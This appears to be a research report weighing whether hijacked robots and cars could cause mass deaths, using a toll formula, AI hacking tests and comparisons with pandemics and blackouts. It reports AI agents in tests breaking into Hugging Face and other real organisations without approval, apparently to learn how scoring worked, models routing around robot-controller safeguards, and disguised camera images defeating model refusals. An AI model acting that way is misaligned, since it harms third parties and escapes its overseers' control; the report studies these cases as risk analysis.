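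The comparison of times was uncontrolled, and the lead author's company makes the AI tool. A separate human-led team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results, so experts may not always need much longer than the AI. The flaws were also simple, including missing logins and default passwords, which the researchers themselves call unsophisticated. The study therefore shows that AI can quickly find flaws left by careless makers. It is weaker evidence of how AI would do against a well-protected robot. The researchers also don't report driving a mower that belonged to anyone else.

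The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a more demanding test in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), AI models achieved all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found a robot arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that the model first mapped the arm's protective zones and movement limits, and that the whole process took a few minutes.

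This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can take over a robot and move it. But a person had to approve every exploit and physical action, and the movement was controlled. As Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, Booz Allen chose both the goals and the environment and didn't name the models, and the test still needs to be repeated independently. Some defences also worked for a while. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, but the models often got around such obstacles by trying another route.

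AI is also getting better at hacking in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above that trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI can't yet tell whether they mark a one-off jump or a faster trend.

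Mythos Preview was also the first AI system to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. These tests used ordinary computer systems, not robots, but breaking into a robot maker's cloud service is much the same kind of work, and it may be the hardest step in hijacking a fleet.

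### Who can use these abilities

The most capable models are not freely available to everyone who might misuse them. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) found that every leading American AI company it tested now restricts its models from carrying out attacks autonomously. But models that refuse to carry out attacks will still help find security flaws.

Terrorists could instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching, but these have been weaker. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the top three commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model. Even the successful models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access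 they didn't have.

This gap may not last. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen expects most of the 18 models it ranked to match Mythos within six months. Booz Allen launched a defensive product alongside the ranking, so it stands to gain if readers see the threat as urgent. It also says that real-world attack ability still trails test scores.

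Criminals are already using AI models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI use at every stage of an attack, from scouting the target to causing the final damage. In one intrusion into Mexican government networks, commercial AI identified a water-sector management system as a route to the industrial controls. Help Net Security notes that there is no evidence the attacker reached those controls.

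### AI agents that attacked without orders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

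On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test in which the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action by the agents against real people and organisations, without the institute's approval.

None of the reported targets was a robot. METR thought the main purpose of the Hugging Face attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked, and an agent with that goal has little use for a robot. But the incidents do show that an attack can start without any human wanting it. A future agent might seize robots if they were useful for its task, and people could get hurt even if hurting them served no purpose. Such an attack would probably be less deadly than one intended to kill, since the agent would have no reason to seek out crowds or keep the machines moving after a collision.

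### From finding a flaw to directing thousands of bodies

An attacker who has broken into a fleet still has to make the machines do something harmful, which is harder with some machines than others. A self-driving car already has software that can follow a road, and a walking robot has software that keeps it upright. The attacker's AI would only have to set their goals, though the machines' own safety checks might still stop it. For a humanoid, even a simple goal such as "find a person and hit them" involves searching rooms, getting through doors and recovering from falls.

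There is much less evidence about how well AI models control robots than about how well they hack. In October 2025 the company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, a test in which language models controlled a robot vacuum on household errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. That result is over a year old, and newer models may do much better. In Booz Allen's test, a newer model moved a single robot arm, but the arm was bolted in place, so the model didn't have to search for a victim.

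Another recent study measured whether models would attempt dangerous tasks, not how skilfully they would carry them out. As the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reports, the American company RoboCurve gave five leading models control of two robot arms and three low-resolution cameras. It asked them to do things such as stabbing a baby-like doll and pouring water into a toaster. Across 900 trials, the results depended heavily on what the models saw:

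| Camera images | Trials in which the model attempted the task |
|---|---|
| Original | 27% |
| Blurred | About 88% |
| Edited to disguise the danger | 97% |

In the edited images, for example, the doll looked like an apple. A hijacker with root access could alter the camera feed in the same way before it reached the model. The model's refusals may therefore offer little protection once an attacker controls a robot's computer. But the study doesn't show that the arms completed the tasks, and a model that mistakes a person for an apple may also aim badly.

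Directing thousands of robots at once would take a great deal of computing. If 10,000 machines each needed a decision every two seconds, the attacker would have to handle 5,000 requests a second. An AI company would probably notice that much unusual traffic. The attacker could instead run a smaller model on the robots, which is why Vermeer and colleagues worry about machines with powerful on-board computers. Most current robots could run only a much weaker model than those in the Booz Allen test.

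The Hugging Face attack suggests that hundreds of AI agents can already coordinate, at least in software. A software agent that fails can try again immediately, often unnoticed, whereas a humanoid that falls down the stairs may need repairs and has probably alerted the household. In the near term, AI is therefore likely to add most to attacks on machines that already drive or fly themselves, which require little physical skill from the attacker.

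Malware that adapts itself to each machine could help an attacker reach more kinds of robot. But as Giuseppe Serio of Upstream told Tom's Guide, the attacker would still need a way into each device, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a worm spreading in the real world.

### States and the makers they can influence

Makers can already send new software to their robots, so a government that can give orders to a maker may be able to reach all of that maker's online robots without finding a flaw. The update would carry a genuine signature, so the robots would accept it. In the toll formula, f for that maker's fleet could be close to the share of its robots that are connected.

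Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Unitree G1 robot connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting up, and reconnected within seconds after an interruption. One of the programs making these connections also handled updates. The researchers argue that because the servers are Chinese infrastructure, China's cybersecurity law could give the state access to the data they receive. They don't report any sign that Unitree or the Chinese government had sent a harmful update.

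Vermeer and colleagues point out that many of the leading humanoid makers are Chinese and China's government supports the industry with public money. They fear that American dependence on these companies would let China spy and carry out sabotage inside the United States. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined three consumer robots, all from makers in China or Taiwan. An American or European maker has the same technical power over its machines, so the concern about China is mainly which government could compel a company to use that power.

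A supplier could also tamper with the AI inside a robot. DeGeurin notes that a trojan like the one in *MuTRAP* would be particularly dangerous for robots that rely on another company's language model. The researchers have since built PROTEA, a second AI system that reviews the robot's plan step by step, and call it "reasonably accurate". PROTEA could catch some hidden instructions, but a state that controlled the robot's software could remove PROTEA.

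The United States has begun to limit this dependence, starting with cars and drones. Besides the ban on Chinese and Russian vehicle software, a 2023 law bars federal agencies from buying Chinese drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for the American market, although people could keep flying the ones they had. The Commerce Department also began investigating in September 2025 whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Vermeer and colleagues suggest going further by securing supply chains, supporting American robot makers and taking a larger part in setting international standards.

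Such measures reduce a foreign government's influence over robots bought in the future. They do little about the robots already in use, and nothing to stop an outsider who finds a flaw in an American product.

### Why a state might hold back

A state that can attack through robots still has good reasons not to in peacetime. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercises said they would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war, so a government would risk a military response for an attack that killed civilians and brought it little advantage. It would also lose its access, since owners would disconnect the machines and makers would fix the flaw. If the robots were its own exports, the attack could also destroy the industry that makes them. Quiet spying carries much less risk and can continue for years.

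This restraint might weaken if a government expected to escape blame, and the players in the exercises struggled to work out who had attacked. But an attack through a Chinese maker's official updates would make people suspect China almost at once. A third party could exploit that suspicion by hijacking Chinese robots to provoke a conflict between China and the United States.

Retaliation is less of a deterrent in war because the attacker already faces it. Even then, a government might gain more from blocking roads and ports than from attacking people in their homes. Vermeer and colleagues list slowing military movements as one aim of a large attack. A state might therefore keep its access to robots in reserve for years, and a lack of attacks in peacetime would be weak evidence of what it could do in a war.

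### The objection that there are easier ways to kill

One argument against catastrophic risk from insecure robots is that anyone capable of using them for a massacre would choose another method. A state that wants to kill thousands of people already has missiles. An AI system able to command a fleet of robots could presumably also attack water or power systems, which are better-established targets. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly linked these attacks to AI.

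The reply is that attackers use whatever means they have. A small group with a capable AI model has no missiles, but it might find a flaw in a fleet of cars already driving among people. A rogue AI could also use robots to act in the physical world without persuading or paying anyone to help. A hijacked fleet could make another attack worse, for example by blocking ambulances after an explosion.

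The objection is convincing for states in peacetime, but less so for terrorists or an AI outside human control. Terrorists would still need a flaw that gives access to the controls of many vehicles at once, which nobody has publicly demonstrated since the Jeep hack. A rogue AI that relied on humanoids would have few robots to use, and many would soon need somebody to charge or repair them.

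## How large the death toll could be, compared with other catastrophes

The size of a fleet limits how many people it could kill, and the toll formula, D = N × f × x × d, makes that limit easy to find. Instead of guessing the death toll, one can choose a toll and work out how deadly the average machine would have to be. If an attacker hijacks every machine in the fleet, f is 1 and the formula becomes:

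x × d = D ÷ N

Here x × d is the average number of deaths per hijacked machine, including machines with nobody nearby. For the roughly 11,000 Yarbo mowers that Makris tracked, 50 deaths would require x × d to be about 0.0045, or one death for every 220 mowers. A thousand deaths would require about 0.09, or one for every 11 mowers. Ten million deaths would require 909 per mower, which is impossible for a machine that most adults can walk away from.

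### How deadly each machine would have to be

The next table repeats the calculation for other fleets, again assuming that the attacker hijacks all of them.

| Fleet | Machines | For 50 deaths | For 1,000 deaths | For 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | 4,000 | 1 per 80 machines | 1 per 4 | 2,500 per machine |
| Unitree G1 humanoids | 5,500 | 1 per 110 | 1 per 5.5 | 1,818 per machine |
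| Yarbo mowers | 11,000 | 1 per 220 | 1 per 11 | 909 per machine |
| All humanoids at the end of 2030 | 540,000 | 1 per 10,800 | 1 per 540 | 19 per machine |
| Shark vacuums that answered a probe | 673,816 | 1 per 13,500 | 1 per 674 | 15 per machine |
| One large carmaker's annual US sales | 3 million | 1 per 60,000 | 1 per 3,000 | 3.3 per machine |

The G1 is one of the best-selling humanoids, but its number comes from a reseller's undated claim and may now be too low. The figure for 2030 is extrapolated from a Goldman Sachs forecast that makers would ship more than 250,000 humanoids that year. If shipments grow steadily from 13,000 in 2025 to 250,000 in 2030, they rise by about 81% a year and total about 540,000 over the period. Using this total as the 2030 figure assumes no robots are scrapped and treats every maker's humanoids as one fleet.

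None of these fleets could plausibly kill ten million people. Each humanoid in the 2030 fleet would have to kill 19, and each car more than three, even though most of the cars would be parked. Hijacking every make of car wouldn't be enough either. If the United States has about 100 million connected vehicles and 7% of them are moving at a given moment, those 7 million would have to kill an average of 1.4 people each, whereas only about one in 200 ordinary crashes kills anyone.

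This conclusion depends on the number of machines, so it could change after 2030. Vermeer and colleagues cite an ABI Research forecast that mobile robot shipments will reach 2.8 million by 2030. A fleet of that size would still have to kill more than three people per robot to cause ten million deaths. Recorded Future (2025) cites a forecast of more than three billion humanoids by 2060, and a fleet of that size would reach the same toll with one death for every 300 robots. The catastrophic-risk view is therefore much easier to defend for the second half of the century than for the near term, if robots become that common and their security stays as poor.

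Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold, which every fleet in the table could reach without any machine doing something physically impossible. For example, the hypothetical battery fires discussed earlier would kill 67 people if one in every 10,000 of the Shark vacuums that replied caused a death.

The California and New York laws set an even lower bar because they also count serious injuries. If a hijacked fleet seriously injured ten people for each one it killed, which is only a guess, five deaths would come with 50 serious injuries. Those 55 casualties would pass the laws' threshold of 50 people if a frontier model had contributed in one of the ways the laws list.

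### Estimates for five fleets

Estimating what an attack might do from what it would require means guessing f, x and d. The values for these three factors in the next table are all guesses, though some start from evidence in earlier sections. Each cell gives a low, a middle and a high value.

| Fleet | f, share hijacked together | x, share with people in reach | d, deaths per such machine | Deaths |
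|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo mowers | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.005 / 0.02 / 0.1 | 0.001 / 0.01 / 0.05 | Under 1 / under 1 / 44 |
| Unitree G1 humanoids | 0.05 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.0001 / 0.001 / 0.01 | Under 1 / under 1 / 35 |
| Waymo robotaxis | 0.05 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.001 / 0.004 / 0.1 | Under 1 / 3 / 320 |
| All humanoids at the end of 2030 | 0.01 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.0001 / 0.002 / 0.05 | Under 1 / 32 / 6,500 |
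| One large carmaker's annual US sales | 0.001 / 0.01 / 0.8 | 0.02 / 0.07 / 0.1 | 0.001 / 0.004 / 0.02 | Under 1 / 8 / 4,800 |

For cars, x is the share on the road. Its middle value comes from the travel survey that Consumer Watchdog used, and the middle value of d comes from ordinary crash statistics. The high values of f and d are close to the assumptions behind Consumer Watchdog's estimate of 3,000 deaths. The middle value of f is 1% because nobody has publicly demonstrated control of the brakes or steering of even that share of a modern fleet.

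The high value of d for the robotaxis assumes that the attacker can steer the cars into people, which is worse than disabling their brakes. For the humanoids of 2030, it assumes that AI has become much better at using a robot's body to find and attack people.

The middle estimates range from less than one death to a few dozen. They apply only if the attack happens and the attacker wants to kill, so they aren't forecasts for any particular year. The high estimates for cars and humanoids reach the thousands. Each is the product of the highest values for three factors. If each factor independently had a one-in-ten chance of being that high, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. The real chance is probably higher, because a very capable attacker could raise several factors at once.

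The estimate for cars also covers only one year's sales. If six model years shared the same flaw, the high estimate would rise to about 29,000 deaths. That is more than the 10,000 deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković consider too few for a global catastrophe, but far below the 10 million that they would count as one.

The most uncertain factor is different for cars and humanoids. For cars, the high value of f is 800 times the low value, compared with 20 times for d and five times for x. We know how many people a car crash kills, but not whether an attacker could get control of a million cars. For the humanoids of 2030, d varies by a factor of 500, f by a factor of 40 and x by a factor of six. Researchers have already broken into humanoids, so most of the uncertainty is about what a hijacked one could do to a person.

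With the middle values of x and d, an attacker would have to hijack about 180,000 cars to cause 50 deaths and about 3.6 million to cause 1,000. Hijacking all 1.4 million vehicles recalled after the Jeep hack would cause about 390 deaths under the same values. The remote attack on the Jeep's brakes was too limited to cause those deaths, but the number of affected vehicles was already large enough for an event far above the thresholds in the state laws.

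Averages are a poor guide to the danger from heavy lorries, because a single lorry can kill so many people. In July 2016 a man drove a 19-tonne lorry into a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86. Someone who hijacked one lorry could therefore pass the 50-death mark, and twelve attacks as deadly as the one in Nice would kill more than 1,000. But the Nice driver chose a seafront full of people watching fireworks, and he could see where he was going. A remote attacker would need control of the steering, a view of the road and a lorry that happened to be near a crowd. Renting a lorry, as the Nice attacker did, is also still far easier than hijacking one.

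### Pandemics, blackouts, chemical releases and drones

An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a hijacked fleet because a pathogen copies itself in its victims. If it killed one in 800 of the world's about eight billion people, ten million would die. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths caused by disruption to health care. In Clade X, a 2018 exercise at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a fictional engineered pathogen killed 150 million people in 20 months.

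Actual biological attacks have been much smaller. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and no engineered pathogen is known to have caused a pandemic. This risk therefore ranks high because of what natural pandemics have done and the worry that technology will make deliberate ones easier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They add that it is hard to judge how much material barriers still hinder attackers. In April 2026 an international group of experts went further, warning that AI was lowering the expertise required for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

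A cyberattack on the power grid would probably kill people indirectly, through cold, heat, failed medical equipment and delayed ambulances. The blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine lasted hours and caused no known deaths, so the best evidence about longer ones comes from accidents and storms. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) linked about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003, which lasted just over a day there. Texas's health department counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in under six months. Parts of the island had no power the whole time, but the storm also damaged roads, houses and hospitals, so it isn't clear how many of those deaths the blackout caused.

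In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled a deliberate attack in which malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. Lloyd's expected deaths to rise but estimated the economic loss instead, at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. That loss alone would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Past incidents involving water systems and hospitals suggest smaller tolls. In 1993 a parasite got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee and made about 400,000 people ill. Hoxie and colleagues later linked roughly 50 deaths to the outbreak, mostly among people with AIDS. The outbreak was an accident, and an attacker trying to repeat it would have to get past the plant's testing as well as its computers. The estimate cited earlier, of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients, covers six years of ransomware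 attacks on hospitals.

Chemical releases have killed thousands. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, while Amnesty International has estimated that more than 7,000 people died within days. In an American government planning scenario from the 2000s, terrorists blow up a chlorine tank in a city and 17,500 people die. Attacks with poison that a group made itself have killed fewer people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed 14 people.

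Attackers using their own drones have already killed more than 50 people in a single attack. On 5 October 2023, drones carrying explosives struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The health ministry counted 89 dead, and nobody claimed responsibility. In Ukraine, United Nations human-rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Armies there used drones in enormous numbers and aimed most of them at soldiers, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people a terrorist could kill in a crowded city.

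| Pathway | Deaths in past events or models | Does the harm spread by itself? | How soon can people stop it? | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked robots and cars | No known mass killing; high estimates of 4,800 to 6,500 above | Only with a wormable flaw, and only among similar machines | Seconds to hours in most cases | A shared flaw and control of movement |
| Engineered pandemic | 14.9 million (COVID-19, for scale); 150 million (Clade X) | Yes, from person to person | Months to years | Specialist skill, materials and a laboratory |
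| Cyberattack on power | About 90 to 3,000 in blackouts with other causes | Failures can cascade through a grid | Hours to months | Access to controls and knowledge of the grid |
| Cyberattack on water | About 50 (Milwaukee, an accident) | Through the pipes | Days to weeks | Access to controls and a failure of testing |
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 42 to 67 Medicare patients in six years | Malware can spread between networks | Days to weeks | Common criminal tools |
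| Large chemical release | 3,787 to more than 7,000 (Bhopal); 17,500 (planning scenario) | The gas drifts but does not multiply | Hours | A large store of toxic chemicals near people |
| Attacker's own drones | 89 (Homs) | No | Minutes to hours | Drones, explosives and pilots |

The times and requirements in the table are rough judgements. They suggest that the death toll from a hijacked fleet would be comparable to that of a blackout or chemical release, which can kill thousands in a very bad case, and not to that of a pandemic. But blackouts and chemical releases have killed that many people before, whereas the figure for hijacked machines comes from multiplying guesses.

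A wormable flaw lets an infection spread from robot to robot, which can raise f toward 1 but no higher. The spread ends when there are no robots left to infect, and the people they injure don't infect anybody, so the attack doesn't become something like a pandemic. People would also notice a robot attack immediately, while a disease can pass through a city before anyone detects it.

Hijacked machines do have one advantage for an attacker, who doesn't have to obtain, store and handle poison, explosives or pathogens, risking arrest or a fatal mistake at each step. Hijacking cars takes only a computer, a security flaw and enough skill. If AI supplies the skill before manufacturers fix their products, the probability of an attack could rise quickly, even though the largest possible death toll would stay the same.

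### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have estimated the probability of several of these disasters, but there appears to be no published forecast of a mass killing with hijacked robots. Recorded Future's prediction of a major incident in the next decade comes closest, but a long factory shutdown would fulfil it.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

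An annual risk of 0.3% and a toll of at least 100,000 amount to at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1.5% amounts to at least 1,500. An attack on cars that killed 3,000 people would need an annual probability of 10% or 50% to match these minimums. Few people who study car security would defend probabilities that high. But even a 1% chance each year would mean an average of 30 deaths a year, which equals the upper estimate for accidents with all the world's industrial robots.

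In an earlier tournament, held by the same institute in 2022, participants estimated the chances of disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median domain expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 and a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would. The forecasters with strong records gave about 2% and 0.8%. Hijacked robots were not a separate category, and they could hardly cause such a disaster by themselves. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even three billion humanoids would have to kill about one person for every four robots.

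In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) comes closer to the view that the harm would mainly be injury and property damage. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. Jackson thinks harmful AI incidents may likewise become a regular part of life. He and a colleague developed scenarios based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and the scenarios' costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more. He writes that the largest would matter to a whole country, but that all of them would fall well below a national or global catastrophe.

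Jackson is writing about AI in general, with robots as one example, so his conclusion isn't a test of robot security. His reasoning does fit fleets that depend on one cloud service, where a single mistake can reach thousands of machines before anybody understands it. He also notes that many smaller incidents can add up to very large harm. Fifty hijackings a year that each killed two people would kill 1,000 people in a decade, as many as one large attack, though no single hijacking would look like a catastrophe.

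### Robots in official lists of AI risks

The best-known official survey of AI risks doesn't treat robots as a separate risk. Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from a panel that more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. They discuss eight topics without ranking them by severity:

- AI-generated content and criminal activity
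- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- reliability
- loss of control
- effects on the labour market
- risks to human autonomy

Elsewhere, the survey does include robotics and navigation systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, among its types of general-purpose AI. A hijacked robot could fall under cyberattacks, reliability or loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also used only evidence published before December 2025, so they couldn't consider the Yarbo and Shark findings or the AI agents that attacked real companies in July 2026.

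The safety frameworks of AI companies have a similar gap. In 2024 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that copies itself without human help, and AI that automates AI research, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The companies have since revised their frameworks. For example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), an attempt to align the limits in such frameworks, still has main sections on cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research.

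Neither of OpenAI's two risk frameworks has a category for robots. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Its four categories are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI prioritises testing for biological abilities because biological threats could be more severe.

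RAND researchers made a similar choice in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), which gives cyberattacks, the misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control as examples of catastrophic harm. For the study, 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds. They didn't estimate how likely each harm was, so the study provides no evidence that they considered robots and dismissed them.

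People who compile these lists may leave out insecure robots because they think the risk is low, or at least lower than the others. The estimates above partly support that judgement. Someone choosing a few dangers that might kill millions would be right to put pandemics ahead of hijacked mowers, cars and humanoids in the near term.

But a list can omit a serious risk for other reasons. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A mass car hijack might meet most of these criteria. It is plausible, its harm would be instantaneous, and thousands of deaths would make it severe. Booz Allen's experiment with a robot arm suggests that the relevant AI abilities are measurable. It is less clear that the risk is new, because people hijacked a Jeep over the internet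 in 2015 without help from AI. A company could therefore leave robots off its list because the danger existed before its models, even if it thought the danger was large.

Existing categories may also cover the main way AI would add to the risk. OpenAI counts attacks on critical systems as cyber offence. It has placed its model Astra at the highest cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework because, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Safeguards against such attacks would also help protect robot makers' cloud services.

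The fit is imperfect, however, because cybersecurity levels measure how difficult a target a model can break into, while the number of deaths depends on what the target can do once someone controls it. A model far below Astra's level might be able to hijack a fleet as badly protected as Yarbo's, and its cybersecurity rating would not show how much harm those machines could do to people.

The other explanation is neglect, and Perlo and colleagues make the strongest case for it. They call the risks of AI in physical machines "critically understudied and poorly understood", and describe an alarming lack of national and international policy on them. They also acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of AI without a body, which partly explains why general lists of risks don't separate them. Vermeer and colleagues argue that the robot industry is still young enough for governments to change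 its designs cheaply, and that this will be harder once robots are common. Their argument holds even if the risk is small today, as long as the number of capable robots grows faster than their security improves.

Officials do seem to pay attention to robots, mostly as a national security issue. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026), a witness warned that AI models trained on Chinese data could soon operate in American homes, ports, hospitals, warehouses and defence facilities. The witness was concerned about who trains the machines and where they might be vulnerable, and the passage gives no death toll.

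The omission is weak evidence for either view, because most of these lists are about what AI models can do, and a robot with a default password is dangerous whether or not an AI model is involved. Product rules are a better guide, and they cover some machines much better than others. UN Regulation No. 155 already covers new cars in the European Union, so cars, which have the greatest potential to kill many people soon, are also among the most closely regulated of these machines. Robot mowers and household humanoids have had no comparable rule. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most connected products, is due to apply to them in full from December 2027.

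## What evidence would separate the two views

Both sides expect researchers to keep breaking into robots, so another demonstration of root access would barely move the argument. An observation helps only if people who hold the two views would have given it different probabilities beforehand. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × p₁/p₂

An observation multiplies the odds of the catastrophic-risk view against the injury-and-property view by the ratio of its probability if the first is right to its probability if the second is right. Suppose the chance that somebody will gain root access to a new robot within a year is 99% if the catastrophic-risk view is right and 97% if the injury-and-property view is right. Seeing it happen would multiply the odds by about 1.02, which would barely change them.

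### An example with invented numbers

A rarer event would be, for example, one hijack that injures people in at least ten places on the same day. Suppose people who hold the catastrophic-risk view give it a 30% chance within a year, and people who hold the other view give it 3%. If it happens, the odds in favor of the catastrophic-risk view rise tenfold (0.30/0.03). If the year passes without it, those odds fall to about 0.72 of what they were (0.70/0.97).

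Somebody who began with 20% confidence in the catastrophic-risk view would have 71% confidence after the attack, or 15% after a quiet year. Four quiet years would lower the starting 20% to about 6%. About seven quiet years would cancel out one attack.

These numbers are useful only if people commit to them in advance, since almost anyone can explain an event afterwards. It would also be a mistake to count a failed audit, a conference talk and a government warning as separate pieces of evidence if they all result from one maker's shared password.

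### Six things to measure

The thresholds in this table are rough suggestions. A result between the two values in the fourth column would leave the odds about the same.

| Observation | Expected on the catastrophic-risk view | Expected on the injury-and-property view | Result that would count | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers whose whole fleet accepts motion commands from one account | Many, including makers of heavy or fast machines | Few, mostly makers of small household machines | Of 20 makers of cars, lorries, large mowers and humanoids, at least five fail, or none does | Independent testers, with the makers' consent |
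| Machines with an independent stop | Under half of those strong enough to kill | Nearly all of those strong enough to kill | Below 50% or above 95% | Safety certifiers and product regulators |
| Time from the first hostile command to a fleet-wide halt, in drills | Hours or days | Minutes | Over an hour or under five minutes | Makers, with outside observers |
| People within reach per machine-hour | Rising fast as robots enter homes, shops and care | Low, because most robots work apart from people | Above 0.5 or below 0.05, for machines that can kill | Makers and operators |
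| AI agents going from an unknown flaw to fleet control in a test range | Success without human help | Break-ins to single machines, but no control of a fleet's movement | Repeated success against several makers, or repeated failure by the best models | Government institutes, universities and security companies |
| The first malicious injuries | Many at once | One at a time | One attack injures people in ten places, or the first 20 attacks each injure one or two people | Police, hospitals and safety regulators |

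For the first row, most of the existing evidence comes from people who happened to examine a robot they owned. Makers sometimes pay for such findings. Modern Robotics reports that Laflamme earned $6,700 for his work on the G1. DJI apparently paid Azdoufal $30,000, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, though it's unclear which finding the money was for. These rewards are a cheap way to find flaws, but they don't show how many makers have no flaws. That requires a planned sample. Even if all 20 makers in a small sample passed, the true share that would fail could be as high as 14%. Testers should start with the largest fleets of dangerous machines, since one failure there would matter more than ten among makers of window-cleaning robots.

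Testers could check whether a robot's emergency stop is independent by taking over its main computer, sending movement commands, pressing the stop, and then trying to restart the robot remotely. A maker's statement that its robot has an emergency stop isn't enough, as Makris's account of the Yarbo button suggests.

### How long a fleet takes to stop

Drills would measure how long it takes to halt a hijacked fleet, which most estimates have to guess. If an attacker hijacked 100,000 humanoids and they killed one person per 10,000 robot-hours of hostile operation (both numbers are invented), the fleet would kill ten people an hour. Halting it after six minutes would mean one death, and halting it after a day would mean 240, if the robots' batteries lasted that long. Halting time matters less for cars at motorway speed, which could crash before anyone at the maker noticed.

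In a realistic drill, only a few people at the manufacturer would know the time in advance. The organisers would use an account to simulate the attacker's and send a harmless command, such as flashing a light, to robots whose owners had agreed to take part. They would then record when staff noticed, when the last robot stopped accepting the attacker's commands, and how many robots never received the order to halt. A second drill should assume that the attacker has locked the manufacturer out of its own servers.

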